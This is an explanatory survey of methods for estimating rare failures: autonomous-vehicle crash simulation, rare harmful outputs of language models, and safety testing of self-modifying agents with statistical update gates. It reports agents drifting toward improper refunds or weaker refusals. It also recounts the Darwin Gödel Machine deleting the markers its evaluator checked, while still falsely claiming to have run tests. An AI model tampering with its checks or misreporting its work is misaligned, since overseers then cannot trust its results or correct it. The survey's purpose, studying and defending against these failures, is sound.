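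Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because moments with almost no risk far outnumbered the few that mattered. The researchers removed the safe moments from the training data, which on a two-lane highway meant more than 99.7% of time steps. They also rewarded the network for making the crash rate estimate more precise rather than for causing crashes. When the network generated its own training data, it caused more and more crashes, but the resulting estimate was too low.

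For 400-metre drives on the two-lane highway, ordinary simulation needed about 190 million drives to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Simulation with the trained traffic needed about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre drives, it needed about 940 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while a simulator supplied virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each for the ordinary method.

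The highway estimate matched the results of 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic on crash rates, types of crash and crash speeds, within the precision of the test. At the reported crash rate, those drives included only about 37 crashes, so the benchmark is uncertain by about a quarter. The track estimates had no such check, because nobody could make 20 million drives on a test track. The highway comparison is good evidence that the reweighting works, but it compares one simulation with another, and neither varied the weather.

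### Rare outputs of language models

An agent that fails once in a million requests will fail about once a day if it handles a million requests a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) describes the analysis of such rare events as "still in its infancy", and most of the methods are from this year.

A language model can fail on a request it usually handles safely, because its answers vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

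To estimate these rates with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. The method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering.

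In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead retrain the model to produce the rare event more often. They tested this on two small models, using events as rare as one in a billion that were simple enough to have known rates. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. That margin is wide, but the estimates can still distinguish a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event. In the same tests, Dorman and Gillman's method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

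An estimate of zero needs care. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling over a model's inputs often returns zero for the rarest outputs because it never finds an input that triggers them. In their tests on very small models, a splitting method was generally less biased than the strongest alternative, which tended to overestimate. The alternative could score better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety tester might.

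Splitting is harder to apply to language models because many of their failures, like the improper refund, have no graded score. *SCARCE* (2026) tries to learn such a score from data. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal representations to judge which unfinished answers are heading towards a failure, then samples more continuations of those.

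Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, chose failures that have a natural score, such as excessively long answers. This let them use splitting on commercial models without access to their internals. Using 3,700 prompts, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort would exceed 20,000 tokens (word fragments) on about 0.03% of prompts. For GPT-5.4 at the "xhigh" setting, they estimated 1.3% using 1,900 prompts. In four other comparisons, the average of five splitting runs agreed with ordinary sampling.

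Those percentages are a poor guide to how often real customers would see the behaviour, because the prompts were strings of tokens chosen at random with the help of a second language model. When the researchers used a different model to generate the prompts, the estimate for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. This is the same problem as with the frequency of ice, but the error is a factor of about 60 instead of three. Eshra and colleagues therefore state that their figures are for comparing models on the same prompts, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

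### Forecasting from a small sample of requests

A tester with 1,000 requests may want to predict how often a model will fail on 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each request's elicitation probability, p, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and then extrapolates from the ten riskiest requests. The method assumes that −ln p for the riskiest requests shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

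For example, suppose that among 1,000 requests, the tenth riskiest has a probability of 0.012% and the riskiest has 0.25%. The values of −ln p are 9 and 6, so the factor is two thirds:

| Riskiest request in | −ln p | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 0.012% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.25% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 6.9% | Forecast |

(The real method fits a line through all ten requests instead of using two.)

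Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These large errors mostly involved tiny probabilities, but they make a single forecast hard to trust. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than too high.

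Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

The forecast also assumes that future requests will resemble the sample, but small differences in wording can greatly change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewrite raised Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers from about one in a million to 19%. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because ten thousand ordinary samples can't confirm a rate of one in a million.

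They then used 30% of the rewritten requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and reported that the forecasts were reliable. But they appear to have divided the rewrites at random, so nearly every original request would have had rewrites in both groups. This is an easier test than forecasting for new requests, because rewrites of the same request aren't independent samples, just as repeated runs in one corridor aren't.

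Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts on different kinds of requests, and they warn that attackers may adapt to the model. They suggest updating the forecasts with real requests during deployment, which would make them less dependent on the original sample.

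## Long simulated runs of agents that learn or rewrite themselves

A self-modifying agent's test result no longer applies once the agent changes, even if the change looks harmless. For example, a refund agent might pass every safety test, then work for a month while keeping notes on what pleased its customers, and write in one of them, "customers rate us highest when we refund at once".

Few reviewers would flag that note as harmful. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely or gives it more authority. The remark about refunds does no damage in one conversation, but it can override the shop's policy once the agent turns it into a rule for every customer. Testers therefore need to test the updated agent, not just read the update.

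### Testing frozen copies along the way

The procedure has six steps:

1. Save the starting agent and run the safety tests on a copy of it.
2. Put the agent through a long series of ordinary simulated tasks with learning switched on.
3. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals, such as every 50 tasks. It must include everything the agent can change: weights, memory, prompts, tools and code.
4. Copy each checkpoint, switch off learning in the copy, and run the same safety tests. Use a fresh copy for each test.
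5. Do the same with a control agent that works through the same tasks but can't save anything.
6. Repeat the whole history several times from the same starting agent.

Learning has to be off during the tests because the agent would otherwise learn from them. An agent that meets the same fraudulent customer at every checkpoint may simply learn to recognise her. The frozen copy must still be able to read its memory, because the memory is also being tested, but it must not be able to write to that memory, even indirectly through a shared folder. Freezing hides failures that happen while the agent is changing itself mid-task, so a few tests should run with learning on, in copies that the tester then deletes.

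The control agent shows whether learning caused a change. If its failure rate also rises, the cause is something other than learning, perhaps an update to the hosted model or a change in the simulated customers.

Saving a checkpoint takes much less compute than testing one, so it makes sense to save more checkpoints than the tester plans to test. If checkpoints are saved every 50 tasks, and the agent is safe at task 500 but unsafe at task 1,000, the tester can test the checkpoint at 750, then one near the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Three or four tests, including the one at 750, narrow the search to the 50 tasks between two neighbouring checkpoints, provided that the agent did not recover and fail again between tasks 500 and 1,000.

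Repeating the history matters because small early differences can make two copies of the same agent develop differently. Suppose five histories of 1,000 tasks end with failure rates of 1%, 2%, 1%, 2% and 34%. None of these agents has a failure rate near the 8% average, and a team that ran only one history would probably have missed the bad one. Running 10,000 tests on each final agent would make the five failure rates more precise, but not the estimate of how often a history goes wrong. Even if all five had ended well, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad histories would be about 45%, by the same formula as for clean runs.

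### Faults in the update process

Testers can inject faults into the process that changes the agent, just as they do with tools and sensors. The golden run is then the agent's whole simulated history without the fault.

| Fault | How to inject it | What it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong feedback | Give a high rating to a refund that broke the policy | Whether one misleading rating becomes a general rule, and whether later correct ratings undo it |
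| Poisoned memory | Add a false note, such as "managers have waived identity checks" | Whether the agent acts on the note or copies it into other notes and tools |
| Interrupted update | Stop the program halfway through saving a change | Whether the agent restarts as the old version, the new one or a mixture |
| Failed rollback | Restore the old memory but leave a tool that the agent built from the bad note | Whether the recovery checks notice that the fault is still there |
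| Damaged evaluator | Make the safety tests report a pass every time | Whether anything stops an agent that is known to fail |

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which wrong feedback arose without anyone injecting it. A customer-service agent handled 100 simulated requests, and a language model rated each reply. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten fixed queries. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

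This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading the logs of a single run, and ten queries is a small sample. A tester could check it by rerunning the same customers from the round-50 checkpoint, several times with the original rating and several times with that rating replaced by a low one. If the agent collapses with the original rating and stays safe with the low one, the rating was the cause.

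Interrupted updates are a particular risk for agents that edit code while it is running. An early example of such an agent is *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which was built to rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides what to rewrite. It reads its own code from the computer's working memory, prompts a language model for changes, and replaces the running functions. With GPT-3.5, it scored 64.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 28.0% for prompting a model to reason step by step.

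If an action causes an error, the agent abandons the rest of its planned sequence and takes the error message into the next step. This keeps the program running, but it doesn't by itself undo the edits made before the error. It also doesn't catch an edit that runs without an error but does the wrong thing. A tester should therefore interrupt the agent after each action in a sequence and compare the resulting code with the versions before and after the full update.

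To prepare for rollbacks, Shao and colleagues recommend testing the recovery mechanism in advance and labelling checkpoints that have passed validation. But a restored agent will meet the same kinds of customers again and may learn the same bad rule. Chen and colleagues found little research on what happens when an agent resumes learning after a repair. They note that one successful attack proves a weakness, but proving recovery requires checking every place where the bad information might become active again. The test should therefore continue after the rollback for at least as long as the fault took to appear the first time.

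An agent can also damage its evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests each new version and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score on the code-repair benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers also asked it to fix its tendency to claim that it had run tests when it hadn't, and scored its attempts with a check that looked for special markers in its logs. One version removed the markers, although its instructions said not to, and the check reported success while the agent was still falsely claiming to have run tests. The researchers could trace the change because they had recorded every modification.

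A tester can keep the check out of the agent's reach and also regularly run it on an old version of the agent that is known to make things up. If that version passes, the check no longer works.

### Adaptive flight control and a glass of whisky

Engineers had already worked with learning systems that changed during use. In the 2000s, NASA fitted a modified F-15 with neural networks that adjusted the flight controls in the air, so that a damaged aircraft would still respond as the pilot expected. In 2007, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported trials that simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that control pitch and help control roll. The engineers simulated the failure on the ground, and then in flight by having the software hold the stabilator still. Because the stabilator still worked, the crew could end the experiment and regain control of it.

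Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the adaptation. Formation flying requires small, exact corrections. The adaptation generally improved pitch response, but it also introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response keep amplifying each other.

The comparison with adaptation switched off revealed both effects. A single overall score could have hidden the second. A test without a pilot could also have missed it, because the oscillation involved the pilot and the adaptive controller reacting to each other. The same may happen when an agent adapts to customers who are also adapting to it, for example by learning which complaints produce a refund.

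*AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), includes a much simpler test of self-modification. An agent crosses a small grid to reach some gold. On the way it can drink whisky, which earns a small reward but makes most of its later moves random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. A learner that values each action as if it will behave perfectly afterwards has no reason to refuse the whisky. The test isolates the mistake of judging a change by its immediate benefit while ignoring its effect on later decisions. However, the tester knows in advance which square changes the agent, whereas any sentence that a language-model agent saves might change it.

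### Changes to weights, memory, workflow and tools

Shao and colleagues compared agents before and after several kinds of self-modification. In three of the four comparisons below, the test was a set of 160 requests for malicious code, which the agent should refuse:

| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, 7B coding model | Requests refused | 31.3% | 0.6% |
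| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, which repairs code | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, which rearranges its own steps | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

Absolute-Zero sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues ran this training for 200 steps on two models and measured safety every ten steps with a different set of harmful requests. Safety declined gradually, whereas the customer-service agent collapsed suddenly. Testers can therefore space checkpoints fairly widely for this kind of training, but may need them after every few tasks for an agent with a memory.

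SEAgent also changes its weights, by training on tasks that become harder as it improves. Its unsafe rate rose from 39.5% to 55.3% on a subset of 140 cases in ten categories, an average of 14 per category. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on cases with reCAPTCHA puzzles. The two versions also seem to have had different numbers of scored cases, since 18.2% fits 2 out of 11 and 71.4% fits 5 out of 7 or 10 out of 14. The overall rise is probably real, but the results for single categories are too uncertain to show which risks grew most.

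SE-Agent, a separate system despite its name, saved strategies from three rounds of work on 50 ordinary software problems without changing its weights. Its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, but its rate of successful attacks rose by only 20, from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases after the change, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack. Measuring only refusals would have overstated the increase in working malware.

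AFlow searched for a better workflow, or sequence of steps, using harmless programming problems. After 20 rounds, the best workflow generated three answers and selected one. The selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer. When the request was for malware, it could therefore pick a program that really contacted the attacker's server over one that only printed a message. Reading the workflow would not have revealed this problem, because the harm depended on which answers were available to select.

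Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task an agent could build a tool, and in the second it could reuse the tool in a setting where security mattered. Across eight models, agents handled an average of 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. In about half of these cases the tool itself was vulnerable, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. There is no matching figure for agents that did the second task from scratch, so the result doesn't show that reuse made agents less safe.

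### When the experience is harmless

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents became less safe after learning from harmless tasks. Seven models saved lessons from tasks on websites or in a simulated household, while their weights stayed fixed. The researchers then gave them harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that the agent carried out. It rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude is only six tasks, but a rise in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark is unlikely to be due to chance.

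Saved lessons also make the prompt longer, and long prompts can impair a model by themselves. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the lessons and padding the instructions to the same length. The attack success rates on BrowserART were:

| Model | Before learning | With lessons | With padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
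| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length therefore explains little of the increase. (These agents kept learning as they worked, while the earlier figures are for a fixed set of lessons.) But the padding was extra instructions, so the test doesn't separate the effect of lessons about completing tasks from that of other text about tasks. A closer control would use lessons of the same length from unrelated work.

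Zhao and colleagues also had people examine cases in which an agent was safe without the lessons and unsafe with them. Usually the lessons had encouraged the agent to act, either with a general routine such as "open, then place" or with a step that was safe only in some settings, such as lighting a flame. But some agents had been safe only because they couldn't produce a plan in the right format, and the lessons fixed the format. This accounted for 26.5% of the household cases for GPT-4o and 38.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lessons made these agents more competent and therefore more dangerous, but not necessarily less cautious. A tester can distinguish a gain in competence from a loss of caution by recording whether an agent refused a request or tried and failed.

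When Zhao and colleagues also saved examples of refusals, attack success rose much less, but the agents refused too often and so completed fewer harmless tasks. A checkpoint test should therefore include ordinary requests too, or an agent that has learned to refuse everything will look like an improvement. Shao and colleagues instead told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules. In 40 cases written so that past success favoured the wrong action, this reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%, compared with zero for agents without any memory.

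### Was learning the cause, and how large is the effect?

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) observed that no benchmark yet tracked an agent's safety over extended self-modification. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced one, built around a simulated personal assistant with 89 files of email, calendars, health records and other data. An agent works through five tasks and may change its instructions, its memory or its tools. The researchers then switch off its learning and give the same five safety tests to it and to a paired agent that never learned.

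The agents that had learned failed 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), and the paired agents failed none. In one case, an agent had built a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have done so by default.

The non-learning agent's failure rate was zero because of how the tests were chosen. Das and colleagues started with tests that this agent had passed, then used a program to rewrite them, searching for versions that only the learning agent would fail. Because this method, called falsification, deliberately searches for failures, the result shows that such failures exist, but not that learning raises the failure rate from zero to 44%.

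Das and colleagues also report results for every test version the program tried. Across these, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the others failed 833 (24.3%). This difference of about 8 percentage points is more informative, but it probably overstates the effect because the program was still searching for tests that only the learning agent would fail. Estimating the effect in ordinary use would require new tests chosen without regard to either agent.

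The 720 tests also come from only 144 learning histories, with five tests per history. The comparison lets testers attribute a failure to the learning process as a whole, but not to a particular note or tool. As Das and colleagues point out, attributing it to one item would require a second agent identical except for that item. A tester with a frozen copy of the agent can create this second agent by deleting the suspect note from the copy, then run the test again.

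A fair control also needs the same resources. In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, Jiang (2026) argues that a gain counts as evidence for self-evolution only if it exceeds what an otherwise similar system achieves on the same budget without self-evolution. Jiang also keeps the evaluation tasks outside the agent's control, so that the agent can't raise its score by choosing easier goals. Both rules apply equally to safety. If the learning agent gets three attempts at each task and the control gets one, the extra attempts could explain some of the difference in their results.

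The experiments on language-model agents meet these conditions only in part:

| Experiment | Comparison without learning | Learning histories | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Paired agent | 144, with tests selected by search | 5 tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues, learning during use | Same model before learning, and with padding | Seven models, no repeats reported | 106 web tasks or 269 household tasks |
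| Zhao and colleagues, long run | Same model before learning | One | Over 800 steps |
| Shao and colleagues, customer service | Same agent at earlier rounds | One | 100 requests |
| Shao and colleagues, SEAgent | Same model before training | One trained model | A complete training run |

Different teams, using different models and kinds of change, have found that learning can make an agent less safe, so the evidence for this is strong. There is only weak evidence about how often it happens, because hardly anyone has repeated an agent's learning history with the same model and tasks. Shao and colleagues averaged their 40 memory cases over three runs, but the memories were written in advance, so the repeats measured variation in the agent's answers, not in what it would learn.

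The simulated runs are also short compared with real use. An agent that handles 50 requests a day would get through 100 in two days and 800 in just over two weeks. In Zhao and colleagues' run of more than 800 steps, attack success rose from about 52% to just over 55%. With 657 test cases, the standard error of that difference is also about 3 points if the two tests are independent, so we can't tell from that run alone whether safety keeps declining or levels off. Their shorter runs mostly showed an early rise followed by a plateau. Even a long plateau would give limited reassurance about an agent with a memory, because the customer-service agent was stable for 50 rounds before a single refund changed its behaviour.

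## Deciding whether to accept each self-modification

An agent that can become less safe as it learns needs an update gate, which accepts or rejects each proposed change to the agent. The gate usually has to judge each change from a limited number of noisy tests. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described an early alternative to testing, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is worthwhile.

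### From proofs to tests

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The search relies on axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, the environment, and the rewards and costs of each action. It looks for a proof that switching to a new program now gives a higher expected future reward than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Once the machine finds such a proof, it switches to the new program, which may replace even the proof searcher.

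Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, and a real machine would also miss those whose proofs take too long to find. For language-model agents, nobody even has the axioms needed to prove that a new note improves the refund agent, because they would have to describe how customers write and how a network with billions of weights responds to them. A tester instead has results such as 93 successes in 100 tasks for the candidate and 90 for the incumbent, a difference that could easily be luck.

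The Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine (see the previous section) are named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but they don't require a proof that a change is beneficial. *PACE* (2026) observes that these and similar agents select changes by benchmark score without treating acceptance as a statistical decision. This is risky when an agent tries many changes. Suppose it tests 100 candidates on the same 500 tasks. None is really better than the incumbent, but each one's result differs from the incumbent's on about 20% of the tasks. The best of the 100 will typically look 4 or 5 points better by chance. If that candidate gives the same answers every time, rerunning it on the same tasks won't reveal the mistake.

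### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test designed for a long series of attempts. Each attempt has five steps:

1. Propose a candidate. Any search method will do, and it may screen candidates on development data first.
2. Freeze the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule, the way of sampling tasks and the statistical test.
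3. Reserve part of an error budget. The attempt gets a number, k, and a permitted error rate, αₖ, before anyone sees a result.
4. Run both versions on the same newly sampled tasks and record the difference in score on each task.
5. Adopt the candidate if it passes the test at level αₖ. Otherwise, keep the incumbent. The attempt uses up αₖ either way, even if it crashes halfway.

The total budget, δ, is the highest acceptable chance of ever adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. One way to divide it is

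αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]

If δ is 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The kth attempt's share is δ/[k(k + 1)], which equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1). The first n shares therefore add up to δ − δ/(n + 1), so the total never exceeds δ.

The theorem states that the chance of ever adopting a non-improving candidate is at most δ. To prove it, let Hₖ mean that candidate k is no better than the incumbent, and Aₖ that the gate adopts it. If the test is valid, the chance that both happen is at most αₖ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. Therefore

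P(Hₖ and Aₖ for some k) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ

The attempts don't have to be independent, which matters because each candidate builds on what happened to earlier ones. But each test must be valid given everything that came before it, so the tasks have to be fresh. Without a shared error budget, a gate that tested 40 useless candidates, each at a 5% false-positive rate, could have an 87% chance of adopting at least one.

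Testers often want to check results as they arrive and stop early, but with an ordinary test, each check gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck. Wu and colleagues offer a test based on betting that allows any number of checks. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of it, say 20%, on the candidate at every task. The stake then grows by 20% when only the candidate succeeds and shrinks by 20% when only the incumbent does. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/αₖ is at most αₖ. On the first attempt, the candidate passes once the stake reaches 40, which takes at least 21 wins.

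### What stricter testing achieved

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a problem small enough for them to know the right answers. A program computed 36 integrals by dividing each curve into intervals, and its score was the share it got right to within a set tolerance. Only the number of intervals could change, and it had seven possible values from 8 to 64. Each trajectory started at 16 intervals and included 40 proposed random changes.

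The simplest rule screened each change on eight sampled integrals and adopted it if it scored higher. Two other rules used the same screening but then required a confirmation test on up to 1,024 further samples. One of these allowed a 5% error rate in every test, and the other used the error budget. The results for 2,000 trajectories at each tolerance were:

| Tolerance | Rule | Trajectories with a non-improving change | Average final score | Paired tests per trajectory |
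|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Confirmation at 5% | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Confirmation at 5% | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Error budget | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.33% | 0 |

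At the looser tolerance, every trajectory that went wrong under screening alone included a change that made the program worse, not just one that had no effect. Most of the damage must have been small or temporary, though, because the average final score was only 1.8 points lower. The error budget removed these mistakes but required about nine times as many tests. At the tighter tolerance, screening alone made no mistakes, so the extra tests didn't help.

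These results show the value of a confirmation test but not of the budget, since a plain 5% test did just as well with fewer samples. In a second set of simulations, with invented gains and losses, the budget reduced the share of trajectories with a non-improving change from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%. But almost all the non-improving changes it prevented had no effect, and it also rejected many useful changes. In one setting where no change could gain more than 0.1, trajectories averaged 0.32 improvements with the budget and 1.30 with the plain test. A strict budget is therefore worthwhile mainly when a single bad change could do serious harm.

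### How many tests the gate needs

Wu and colleagues also give a formula for how many paired tasks are enough. For a true gain μ, on a score from 0 to 1, and a chance β of missing it, the number is

n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

Take a gain of 0.02, a budget of 5% and a 90% chance of detecting the gain. On the first attempt, αₖ is 0.025, so the two square roots are 1.92 and 1.52. Their sum squared is 11.8, and 2/μ² is 5,000, which gives about 59,000 pairs. Later attempts need more:

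| Attempt | Permitted error rate | Paired tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 59,000 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 69,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 92,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 126,000 |

The first attempt takes 118,000 runs, or 82 days on one machine at a minute per run. The budget accounts for little of this, as the hundredth attempt needs only about twice as many pairs as the first. The size of the gain matters far more, because halving it quadruples the number of pairs.

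The formula is pessimistic because it allows for the largest possible variation in scores. Two versions of an agent usually get the same result on most tasks, so a test that counts only the tasks where their results differ can need fewer pairs. If the candidate alone succeeds on 6% of tasks and the incumbent alone on 4%, the gain is still 0.02, but the first attempt needs only about 2,700 pairs.

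Wu and colleagues used this kind of test on an image classifier that they trained further at lower learning rates. In 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, the first candidate alone was right on 3,941 and the incumbent alone on 954, so the gate adopted the candidate. The second candidate had scored 0.43 points higher than the incumbent on the development images. But in 25,000 new draws, it alone was right on 401 and the incumbent alone on 405, so the gate kept the incumbent. Each confirmation took about half a minute, while all the training took more than four hours. For an agent that needs several minutes per task, confirmation would take much longer than training.

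### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that the tasks come from the same distribution throughout. Suppose a candidate for the refund agent does 2 points better on honest requests and 20 points worse on fraudulent ones. If 5% of requests are fraudulent, its average gain is 0.9 points and it should pass. But if word spreads that the agent is easy to fool and fraud rises to 15%, the candidate is on average 1.3 points worse than the old version. The change itself altered the distribution, so even a perfect sample of last month's customers would have led to the wrong decision. A gate based on average scores can also approve a large loss on a small group of cases. If those cases matter for safety, they need their own requirement.

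Reusing test data also weakens the guarantee. Both of the classifier's confirmation tests used the same pool of 49,968 images. This was valid because each test drew a new random sample after the candidate was frozen, but the result applied only to accuracy on those images. An agent that had memorised the answers to a fixed pool of tasks would pass such a test but might be no better with new customers. Testers can guard against this by keeping some tasks back for a final audit. Wu and colleagues kept back 12,804 images, on which the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better than the incumbent.

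The second major assumption is that the agent can't alter its evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine broke this assumption when it removed the markers its evaluator checked for. More paired tests would only have made that false result more precise. Wu and colleagues therefore keep four things out of the agent's reach: the evaluator, access to the confirmation data, the code for the statistical test, and the record of the remaining budget. The record needs protection because an agent that could reset k to 1 after a restart would get a new budget each time.

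*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes precautions for an agent that edits its own harness. Its developers run the agent in isolated sandboxes, limit its network access while it proposes changes, and accept only edits to the harness. They also scan its test runs for signs that it obtained the answers without doing the task.

A completely fixed evaluator may be wrong. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows changes to the agent's local evaluator only when its verdicts differ from the real-world evaluator's. That is a reasonable compromise if the agent can't change the real-world evaluator. Under Wu and colleagues' rules, though, a certificate obtained with the old evaluator doesn't authorise the new one, so someone has to justify the change separately.

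### A good checkpoint can come from a bad procedure

A certificate for a checkpoint doesn't apply to the procedure that produced it. When the classifier's first candidate passed, the test justified installing those weights, but not a rule that future training should always use the lower learning rate, because another run with a different random seed might turn out worse. For the same reason, a test of the refund agent's memory after one month doesn't certify the way it writes notes. In the earlier example of five learning histories, only one ended badly. A gate that tested one of the other four agents would have correctly accepted it, but the result wouldn't have shown that the agent's learning process was reliable.

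To certify a procedure, the tester has to treat an entire training run as one observation. Each of the classifier's candidates took about 23 minutes to train, so a test with 59,000 pairs of runs would take more than five years on the same graphics card. A test suited to small variations between training runs would need fewer pairs, but still far more computing than a test of one checkpoint. The tester could instead certify each new checkpoint before it is used, which takes less computing but prevents the agent from saving lasting changes between tests.

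### Limiting what the agent can become

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask whether an agent can keep learning reliably from limited data while it expands the range of things it could learn. They measure that range by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way.

In one example, a learner separates points on a line with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. A polynomial of degree d can match any labels on d + 1 points. Once the degree reaches 19, the learner can fit any labels, even random ones, on 20 examples, so a perfect score on those 20 is no evidence of how well it will do on new examples.

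Their main theorem concerns a standard guarantee in learning theory: with enough examples, a learner will probably get close to the best model in its family, whatever distribution the data come from. They prove that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if all the models the agent could reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough, because any single fixed program has a VC dimension of zero, while the set of all possible programs has an infinite one.

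Their two-gate rule enforces such a limit. It accepts a change only if:

- the candidate's measured error on validation data is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ, and
- the new family of models stays inside a larger family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.

Here ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any model in the larger family, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. If ε is 3 points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by 7 points. Up to 6 of these could come from errors of 3 points in each measurement, so the true error falls by at least 1 point. Because every accepted change lowers the true error by at least this much, an agent with a true error of 20%, in a family whose best model has an error of 10%, can make at most ten changes.

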